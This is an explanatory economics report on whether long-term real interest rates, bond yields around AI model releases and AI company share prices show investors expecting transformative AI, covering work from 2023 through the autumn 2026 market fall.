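For AI, much depends on how long the equipment lasts. Railway lines from the 1840s could carry trains for generations, and fibre laid in 1999 was still useful when demand caught up. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI-related capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as Nvidia's graphics chips. Buildings and power connections last much longer, but most of the chips would be obsolete if demand for AI arrived ten years late.

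## Long-term interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Shares in AI companies can crash even if AI succeeds, as internet shares did in 2000. Some economists therefore try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from long-term government bonds. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or human prospects as much as the industrial revolution did.

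People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. But rates were low. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also cited interest rates and other asset prices as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

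### How growth and extinction raise the rate

Suppose someone can lend $1 today and get back 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. The lender values next year's dollar less because of impatience, ρ. If consumption grows by g in the meantime, an extra dollar will also matter less, by a factor of (1 + g)ᵞ. Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call it risk aversion, because it also determines how much people dislike gambles. With γ at 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar. Finally, there is a probability h that humanity doesn't survive the year, in which case the dollar is worth nothing. The loan breaks even when

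(1 + r) × (1 − h) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)ᵞ

At a higher rate everyone would want to lend, and at a lower rate everyone would want to borrow, so the rate settles at this level. When all the numbers are small, it is approximately

r = ρ + γg + h

Without h, this is the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics. With 1% impatience, risk aversion of 1 and 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would raise it to 4%. Without that risk, growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for transformative AI, would raise it to 31%.

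The yield on a long-term bond averages the yearly rates over its life. If everyone knew that 30% growth would begin in year 20, a 30-year bond would yield

(20 × 3% + 10 × 31%)/30 = 12.3%

If there is a 20% chance of the boom, the yield rises only to about 3.7%, less than the 4.9% that a fifth of this increase would give. With continuous compounding, a bond that pays $1 in year 30 is worth 41 cents today if there will be no boom but only 2.5 cents if there will be one, since a dollar will mean so little to people that rich. The bond's price is therefore 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 2.5, or about 33 cents, which is a yield of 3.7%. The yield would be 5.1% if the chance of a boom were 50%, and 7.6% if it were 80%.

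Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the case where nothing dramatic happens. If the 20% chance were of extinction instead, the yield would be almost the same (3.74%). As a rule of thumb, the extra yield on a long-term bond is a little less than the yearly probability of transformative AI, whether investors expect it to be wonderful or fatal.

### What low rates could rule out

Chow and colleagues put several forecasts of transformative AI into a model of this kind. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned and cause extinction, and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year.

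| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The third row is the paper's main case, which uses a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The 30-year rate in this case is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% only raises the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

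Real rates in Chow and colleagues' historical data never exceeded 5%, so the rates in the last two rows are far above any of them. This is good evidence that investors in 2022 were not confident of transformative AI within a decade, but much weaker evidence about whether they saw a smaller chance of it. Even with no transformative AI, the model gave a rate of 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. That error of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the rise that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have caused. Chow and colleagues reply that the change in the rate is more informative than its level, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been if investors had never heard of AI.

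### Why share prices are ambiguous

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that share prices are hard to interpret as a forecast of transformative AI, although they seem a more natural place to look than interest rates. Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it should lower share prices, while hope of abundance should raise them. The companies that build transformative AI might not keep the profits if they have promised to cap them or if a government seizes them. The winner might also be a private company, as OpenAI was, and its success could even hurt listed companies.

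The last reason is that faster growth also raises the discount rate. For a share whose payout D grows at a rate g forever, putting the Ramsey rule into the earlier formula P = D/(r − g) gives

P = D/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

When γ is 1, growth has no effect on the price. With 1% impatience and γ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 3% lowers the price from 33 times the payout to 25 times. With γ at 0.8, the same change raises it from 167 times to 250. Macroeconomists usually choose values of γ at which faster growth lowers the price, and finance researchers choose values at which it raises the price. The formula ignores risk, but it shows that good news about growth could push the average share price either way.

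Land and commodities have similar problems. They could become very valuable if AI replaced labour but still needed space and raw materials. However, higher discount rates and the risk of extinction would lower their prices.

### Evidence that rates follow growth

The argument holds only if real interest rates rise with expected growth in practice. This is hard to test because most government bonds are not protected against inflation, so calculating their real yields requires an estimate of expected inflation, which researchers have usually based on past inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they could, such as American TIPS. Payments on these bonds rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. For a larger sample, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted the inflation predicted by professional forecasters in a survey covering 89 countries.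 They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point faster over the next decade, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were 0.60 to 0.65 points higher. In the larger sample, the difference was only 0.19 points. Chow and colleagues trust comparisons of changes over time more, because these remove some of the measurement error. In all twelve of these comparisons, real rates rose when growth forecasts did, by about half a point on average for each extra point of growth.

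These results support the direction of the effect the argument predicts, but not its size. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The researchers also left out cases where forecasts of GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they say the direction of the results is the same when those cases are included. Applying the estimates to transformative AI means extrapolating from movements of at most half a point to one of 28 points.

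In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, real interest rates have been higher before decades of faster growth. Based on this pattern, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the ten-year periods overlap heavily and provide far fewer independent observations than the number of data points suggests.

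The 2023 paper left a section for causal evidence from patent announcements but had no results yet. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) reports that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates. Over a year or two, rates can instead affect growth, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them.

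### Traders who never get paid

It is not obvious that anyone has a reason to push rates to the right level. A trader who correctly predicts extinction will be dead before the profit arrives, and extra money will hardly matter to one who correctly predicts abundance.

Chow and colleagues answer that traders can profit before transformative AI arrives. If other investors come to expect it, rates will rise and bond prices will fall, and anyone who bet on this beforehand can take the profit while it is still useful. The bet can still fail if rates first move the other way and the trader cannot afford to keep it open, or if AI takes over so suddenly that investors have no time to react. Borrowers can gain without a rise in rates. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and can borrow $10 for that year at a real rate of 0%, expects to repay only $5 on average. People with this belief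 should keep borrowing until the real rate reaches 100%.

This answers the claim that nobody could profit, but traders still need others to change their minds in time. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 could lose money for years before that happens, which is the usual problem with long-dated arbitrage. People who expect extinction can also borrow only so much, because lenders who don't share that view will worry about being repaid. A small group of well-informed investors may therefore have little effect on the rate.

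The claim that frightened people save less is also open to doubt. The best evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence about threats to everyone is scarcer. Chow and colleagues cite a study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found that national saving tended to be lower where more people feared nuclear war, but they call this result only suggestive.

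### Models in which rates stay low

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one person. If AI makes a few people very rich and most people poorer, the growth rate of the whole economy may not matter much for interest rates. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on them. They also think growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless the benefits spread through the economy.

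A model by the economist Caleb Maresca gives the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people who determine the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. If those people expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the Ramsey rule with the earlier values gives a rate of zero (1% − 1%), however fast the economy grows.

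Future winners would like to borrow against their gains, which would push rates back up. But they may not be able to borrow much against wealth that doesn't exist yet, or may not want to if they are unsure of getting it. In Maresca's model the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%, so the gains are evidently very risky.

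The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which each household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Households therefore compete for wealth, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when they might become poorer. If growth follows a bell curve, the rule becomes

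r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of growth. With γ at 2, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point. A standard deviation of 10 points lowers it by 2 points, enough to cancel out the effect of an extra point of growth.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimated how large this effect might be. They calculated that the amount companies are investing in AI implies expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. Yet the risk-free rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about 3 points. If they are right, investors could already expect very fast growth without long-term rates rising much. This is a more serious problem for the argument than traders who never get paid, because it can occur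 even if no one is making a mistake.

Another objection is that the value of an extra dollar may not fall as quickly with rising income as the rule assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds 30 healthy years of life, even people who expect to be rich have good reason to save for them. Rates could also stay low if people care mostly about how their income compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everyone equally would not make an extra dollar matter less. Chow and colleagues accept both points but note that neither applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

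### Bond yields around model releases

The way interest rates move when investors learn something about AI may be more useful than the level of rates, which can be hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell on average, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on TIPS and corporate bonds fell too.

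To test whether this was due to chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how often yields moved as much. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of such a result by chance was 3.9% with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% with 30 days. A second test, which shifted the yields forwards and backwards in time relative to the releases, gave 8% and 15% respectively.

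The results are stronger when the releases are split by whether they seemed to bring general AI closer. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17, and the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

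The findings hold when any single release is removed. Without the three most influential releases, they still point in the same direction but can lose statistical significance. One reason for caution is that OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the collapse also moved bond yields. Another is that releases came so close together in 2025 that every trading day that year fell within 30 days of at least one. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works properly only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

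Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used windows of only three days, which contain far less unrelated news. Ten-year TIPS yields fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day on the 75 days around 26 releases, or nearly one percentage point in total. Most of the releases they studied are the same as Andrews and Farboodi's, so the result tests the method more than it adds new evidence.

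Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the 24 closed releases in the sample and rose by about ten around the 23 open ones, so the total effect was close to zero. These opposite reactions are odd if investors are responding to technical progress, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may think that closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies while open models spread them, or the pattern may be a coincidence. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result.

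### Why good news might lower yields

These studies found the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. In 2025, Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's first version under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and answered the question with "No". The July 2026 version suggests that investors do take transformative AI seriously as a possibility, since news about AI moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to it.

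In a simple model like the one above, each release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lower the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, Andrews and Farboodi get a total of 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. Neither total is believable. It would be strange for investors to expect much slower growth because AI was improving faster than forecasters had thought. And the yearly chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.9 points only if it had been at least 2.9% in late 2022, which compounds to nearly 60% over 30 years. By the earlier rule of thumb, a chance that high would have added almost 3 points to the 30-year real rate, which was only 1.6%.

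Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more plausible explanation based on public finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises, but much government spending does not. Official US estimates imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions. Good news about growth therefore makes it more likely that the government can repay its debts without inflation, so investors accept a lower yield.

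They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. In Andrews and Farboodi's first version, yields fell by an average of about nine basis points over the 15 days around each of the 17 releases. A rise in expected growth of about 0.013 points per release, or roughly 0.2 points for all 17, would explain that. A rise of that size is much easier to believe than a fall of 1.5 points.

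The calculation depends on assumptions about the distant future, since official projections show the government running deficits for the next 30 years. It also assumes that Congress would not give away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. If investors had become less worried about American debt, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change.

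| Explanation | Why good AI news would lower yields | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes | People have more reason to save | The changes in belief would have to be implausibly large |
| Gains go mainly to shareholders | Bondholders expect to be poorer, or rich shareholders save their gains | The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no lasting unusual rise around releases |
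| Healthier public finances | The government is more likely to repay without inflation | Default insurance did not clearly get cheaper |
| Lower inflation | The central bank can keep interest rates lower | Yields on TIPS, which already exclude inflation, also fell |

The public-finance explanation fits the size of the movements best, but it can't explain why expected short-term rates also fell. Christensen and Rudebusch used four statistical models to estimate the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds. This expected rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around the releases, so the safety of government debt can't explain the whole decline in yields.

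None of the explanations accounts for why yields fell around encouraging releases but did not rise around disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that few releases were really disappointing. Even around the 13 releases that moved the Metaculus date later, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

### Real yields in 2026

Thirty-year real yields reached about 3% in 2026, near an 18-year high, and ten-year TIPS yielded 2.89% on November 19. Both yields were 1.6% at the end of 2022, but the rise does not by itself show that investors now expect transformative AI.

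If AI caused the whole rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the 30-year rate, the rule of thumb would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the yearly probability of transformative AI by the same amount. That adds up to roughly a one in three chance over 30 years. But the 30-year real rate had already risen by 2 points during 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Chow and colleagues attributed the 2022 rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's higher interest rates.

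The yields also give no sign that investors expect a boom to start in a particular decade. If a 30-year bond yields 3% and a ten-year bond yields 2.89%, the rate for the last 20 years is about

(30 × 3% − 10 × 2.89%)/20 = 3.06%

Investors confident of 30% growth from the 2040s would demand far more than that. But a small chance of transformative AI, spread evenly over the years, would raise yields at all maturities by about the same amount, so the gap between them would barely change.

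To find out what had pushed rates up, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the expected long-run real short-term rate around three kinds of news. Overall, the rate rose by an average of 116 basis points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. It rose by 23 basis points around news about taxes, spending and deficits, but fell by 28 around AI releases and by 23 around Federal Reserve meetings. Most of the rise therefore happened on other days, which they call a puzzle. Similar rises in other countries suggest that part of the cause is global.

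Their data end before the 2026 rise in yields, when AI companies began borrowing on a much larger scale. Pound Sterling Live (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate of $489 billion of AI-related debt so far that year, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. In May, yields on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds reached their highest level since 2007. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that analysts blamed AI investment, fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve.

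AI borrowing can raise Treasury yields because both kinds of debt compete for the same investors. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that about $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds would, after adjusting for maturity, add an eighth as much long-term debt to the market as the Treasury was selling, which is enough to matter. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) finds that the highest-rated AI borrowers have paid only slightly higher interest rates than the Treasury, but that for many big technology companies the gap has been widening slowly towards more normal levels since autumn 2025. A wider gap suggests that the two kinds of debt are less alike and therefore compete less.

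Borrowing partly reflects growth expectations, since companies build data centres because they expect customers. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted that an AI boom would raise real rates by increasing demand for investment. But such a rise would reflect the expectations of technology executives and their lenders. It would occur even if most savers thought their own lives would hardly change, and companies can borrow heavily for a profitable product that falls far short of transforming the economy.

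Deficits are another strong candidate. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of Treasury bonds, which now lose value on bad news about public finances. Official projections of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP between 2020 and 2025. This probably affected long-term bond yields more than the short-term rates investors expect.

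Monetary policy is harder to judge, partly because Federal Reserve officials disagree about AI. Michael Barr, one of its governors, said in February 2026 that AI would probably raise the long-run real rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, now its chair, expects AI to lower inflation by making production cheaper, which could allow lower interest rates. Fear of inflation can raise TIPS yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond with higher rates, but it should not raise them on its own.

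In one week of October 2026, Treasury yields and AI shares fell together. This fits the view that hopes for AI had been holding rates up, because disappointment would lower both. It fits the borrowing explanation equally well, since companies may build fewer data centres and sell fewer bonds when their shares fall. Treasury bonds are also safer than shares, so investors often buy them when shares fall, and investors may expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates if the economy weakens. The deficit explanation fits least well, because lower share prices and slower growth would reduce tax revenue, which should push yields up. A single week can't show why yields had risen over the previous four years.

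In a podcast recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). Yields have risen since then, but that does not settle the question, because heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies could have raised them even if investors' beliefs about transformative AI had not changed.

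## AI shares from ChatGPT to the autumn 2026 fall

Interest rates reflect investors' worries about inflation and public debt as well as their hopes for AI. Share prices reveal more about which companies investors expect AI to help or harm, and these expectations have changed several times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Each large price movement amounts to a dated forecast that we can check against later events.

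### Which companies gained from ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) tested whether investors favoured companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. They had a language model score 19,265 tasks from a database of 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A company's exposure was the average score across its employees' occupations. Among the largest companies, IBM, Intuit and S&P Global ranked near the top, while Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla ranked near the bottom.

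In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in all. The gap did not close afterwards. It appeared within industries and outside the technology sector, so it was not just a rally in technology shares. But two weeks is a short sample, and these two included an inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting.

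A gain of 5% was a modest forecast. A company that pays $60 in wages for every $10 of profit would raise its profit by about 5% if it permanently cut its wage bill by 0.8% and kept the savings. Over the following year, the exposed companies advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations and became more profitable, which was consistent with the forecast. But investors missed the biggest winner, Nvidia, whose shares fell in the month after the release.

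*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures exposure by how closely a company's shares move with growth in the use of AI models. Buying shares in the most exposed companies and shorting the least exposed earned 0.6% a week, or more than 30% a year. Retailers had the highest exposure on this measure, but Walmart and Target were near the bottom of Eisfeldt and colleagues' list, so the two methods measure different things. The high return could mean that investors kept underestimating AI, or that they demanded extra return for holding shares that would suffer if AI disappointed. The study appeared before the autumn fall, so it could not show how large that risk was.

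### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the loss in market value at about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss in stock market history at the time.

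Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains the reasoning behind the fall. If a company could train and run a leading model so cheaply, forecasts of demand for AI chips were too high. This holds only if lower prices don't lead people to use much more AI. If each task needs a tenth of the computing but customers want twenty times as many tasks, demand for computing doubles.

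AI usage did grow rapidly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, it rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Its shares fell further in spring 2025, when new tariffs pushed down the whole market, but they were back at their pre-DeepSeek price by June.

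The 17% fall was still not necessarily a mistake. A one in three chance that Nvidia would turn out to be worth half as much would have justified it, and nobody could be sure how customers would respond to cheaper AI. The timing is harder to defend, because DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure on December 27, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. The news in January was that R1 matched a leading model and, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) noted in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, that DeepSeek's app topped the download charts in Britain, the United States and China.

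Investors reacted differently in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model. The table gives Taboga's figures. The chip index is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
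| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 was also close to the best models, but Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's leading model and a much smaller discount than DeepSeek's. The release therefore gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips, but it increased competition for Zhipu and MiniMax, which had few other businesses. Taboga does not claim that the release caused all these losses, because chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran escalated in the same days.

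### The software sell-off of early 2026

On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%. Bloomberg Government put that day's losses across software, financial services and asset management at $285 billion. By Wednesday, American software and services shares had fallen for six days in a row, losing about $830 billion, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

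Investors had reversed an earlier forecast. Analysts told Reuters, in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), that people had once expected data and professional services companies to benefit greatly from AI. Intuit, which sells software, and S&P Global, which sells financial data, were among the companies most exposed to AI in Eisfeldt and colleagues' study. In 2022 high exposure seemed to mean that a company could save on wages, but by 2026 it could also mean that its customers might use AI to do the work themselves.

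*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found, in a small exploratory event study of 31 companies around news on February 24, that the sharpest losses came in the group whose revenue AI threatened most directly.

Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026) calculates that the average software stock in the S&P 500 fell 27% between the end of 2025 and April 10, although profits held up. By the autumn, these stocks had regained about 94% of the loss. Analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October, and several said fears of AI disruption had been largely overstated (CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026)).

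But investors still held their gloomier forecast. The median software company traded at 26.6 times its expected earnings at the start of the year, 17.5 times at the April low and 16.7 times in the autumn. By the formula P = D/(r − g), if companies paid out all their earnings and the discount rate stayed the same, the drop from 26.6 to 16.7 means investors expected long-term growth to be 2.2 percentage points a year slower. Share prices recovered because near-term profits rose, which is weak evidence about the more distant threat. Kodak's profits also recovered in the late 1990s, shortly before film sales collapsed.

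### The fall that began in October 2026

Nvidia's shares reached their record on October 6, 2026. The chip index had peaked earlier in the year but was still up 87.5% since January that day. Later that month the index fell for at least seven trading days in a row, erasing about $2 trillion in market value (Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks’ On Track For 8-Day Slide Erasing $2 Trillion*). At the end of November it was about 45% below its peak, and Nvidia was nearly 40% below its record.

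Prices rose and fell sharply. The table tracks Nvidia, using Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, and later market reports. The figures for November 23 and December 4 are calculated from daily changes.

| Close on | Nvidia compared with October 6 | News around that date |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | −47.5% | Reuters reported that regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting |
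| November 23 | −31% | Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| December 1 | −34% | AI shares were recovering |
| December 4 | About −41% | A report said Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing |

The S&P 500 fell 11.6% between October 6 and November 20, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9%. On December 4 the chip index was still up 32% for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). It had lost about 30% since October 6.

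Anthropic went public during the autumn 2026 fall, selling shares at $83 and raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026)). That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others may receive later. Trading opened on November 19 at $111.50. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day and briefly fell below $83 the following week, but were back at $110.76 on December 1 (The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026)). They reached a new high on December 3.

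Reporters and analysts gave many reasons for the wider fall:

- **Spending.** Investors doubted that data centres would earn enough to pay for themselves. In early December, Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.
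- **Debt.** Technology companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres, and insuring their bonds against default was becoming more expensive (*Halbleiter-Crash* (2026), a German market report).
- **Interest rates.** The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5.08% on December 2, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)).
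- **Competition.** Investors worried about new Chinese suppliers of memory chips.
- **Politics.** In the November elections, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres, and Congress was considering tighter controls on chip exports.
- **Nvidia's management.** Huang resigned in November after a scandal over an affair, and returned eleven days later.

Explanations like these are easy to invent after a price has moved, and most of these causes acted at the same time. Huang's return comes closest to testing one of them separately. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its market value (NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Rally Hits A Wall*). Part of the jump came from short sellers buying shares to close their positions, and the shares soon lost some of the gain. Even so, much of Nvidia's earlier fall evidently reflected worries about the company's leadership.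 Those worries can't explain why shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, were 70% below their 2025 peak by the end of November.

### Why shares can fall while the technology speeds up

Investors had little reason to think AI progress itself was slowing. On November 10 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all its contributors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. A week later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. That month AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

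Good results raise a share price only if they are better than investors expected. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and pays all its profits to shareholders. Investors expect those profits to grow by 50% a year for four years and then stop growing, and the discount rate is 10%. The company is then worth about $4.4 billion. If investors decide that the growth will last only three years, its value falls by 29% to $3.1 billion, even though it will still report the same record profits for the next three years.

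Debt can turn a small fall in expected income into a large loss for shareholders. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money. If the expected income from the data centre falls by 15%, its value drops to $8.5 billion. The company still owes $8 billion, so the shareholders' stake shrinks from $2 billion to $500 million, a loss of 75%.

Competition can pass the benefits of better technology to customers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold, but their share of total use on the platform fell from 64% to 23% as customers moved to models that anyone can download. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, so these figures may overstate the change in the whole market.

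Higher discount rates most reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates how much annual revenue Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the $965 billion valuation it received in May 2026. It assumes that Anthropic eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash after all costs and investment, and that revenue grows by 2% a year after the tenth year. At a discount rate of 10%, Anthropic would need revenue of $638 billion. At 15%, it would need $1.47 trillion, and about 75% of the company's value would come from money it earns after the tenth year. A single quarter's results would then matter almost entirely as evidence about the distant future.

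Government bond yields rose by much less than five percentage points in 2026. However, a share that costs 25 times its next annual payout loses a fifth of its value if the discount rate rises by just one point and expected growth stays the same. Higher yields could therefore explain a moderate fall in AI shares, but not a 45% fall.

### Was it a bubble?

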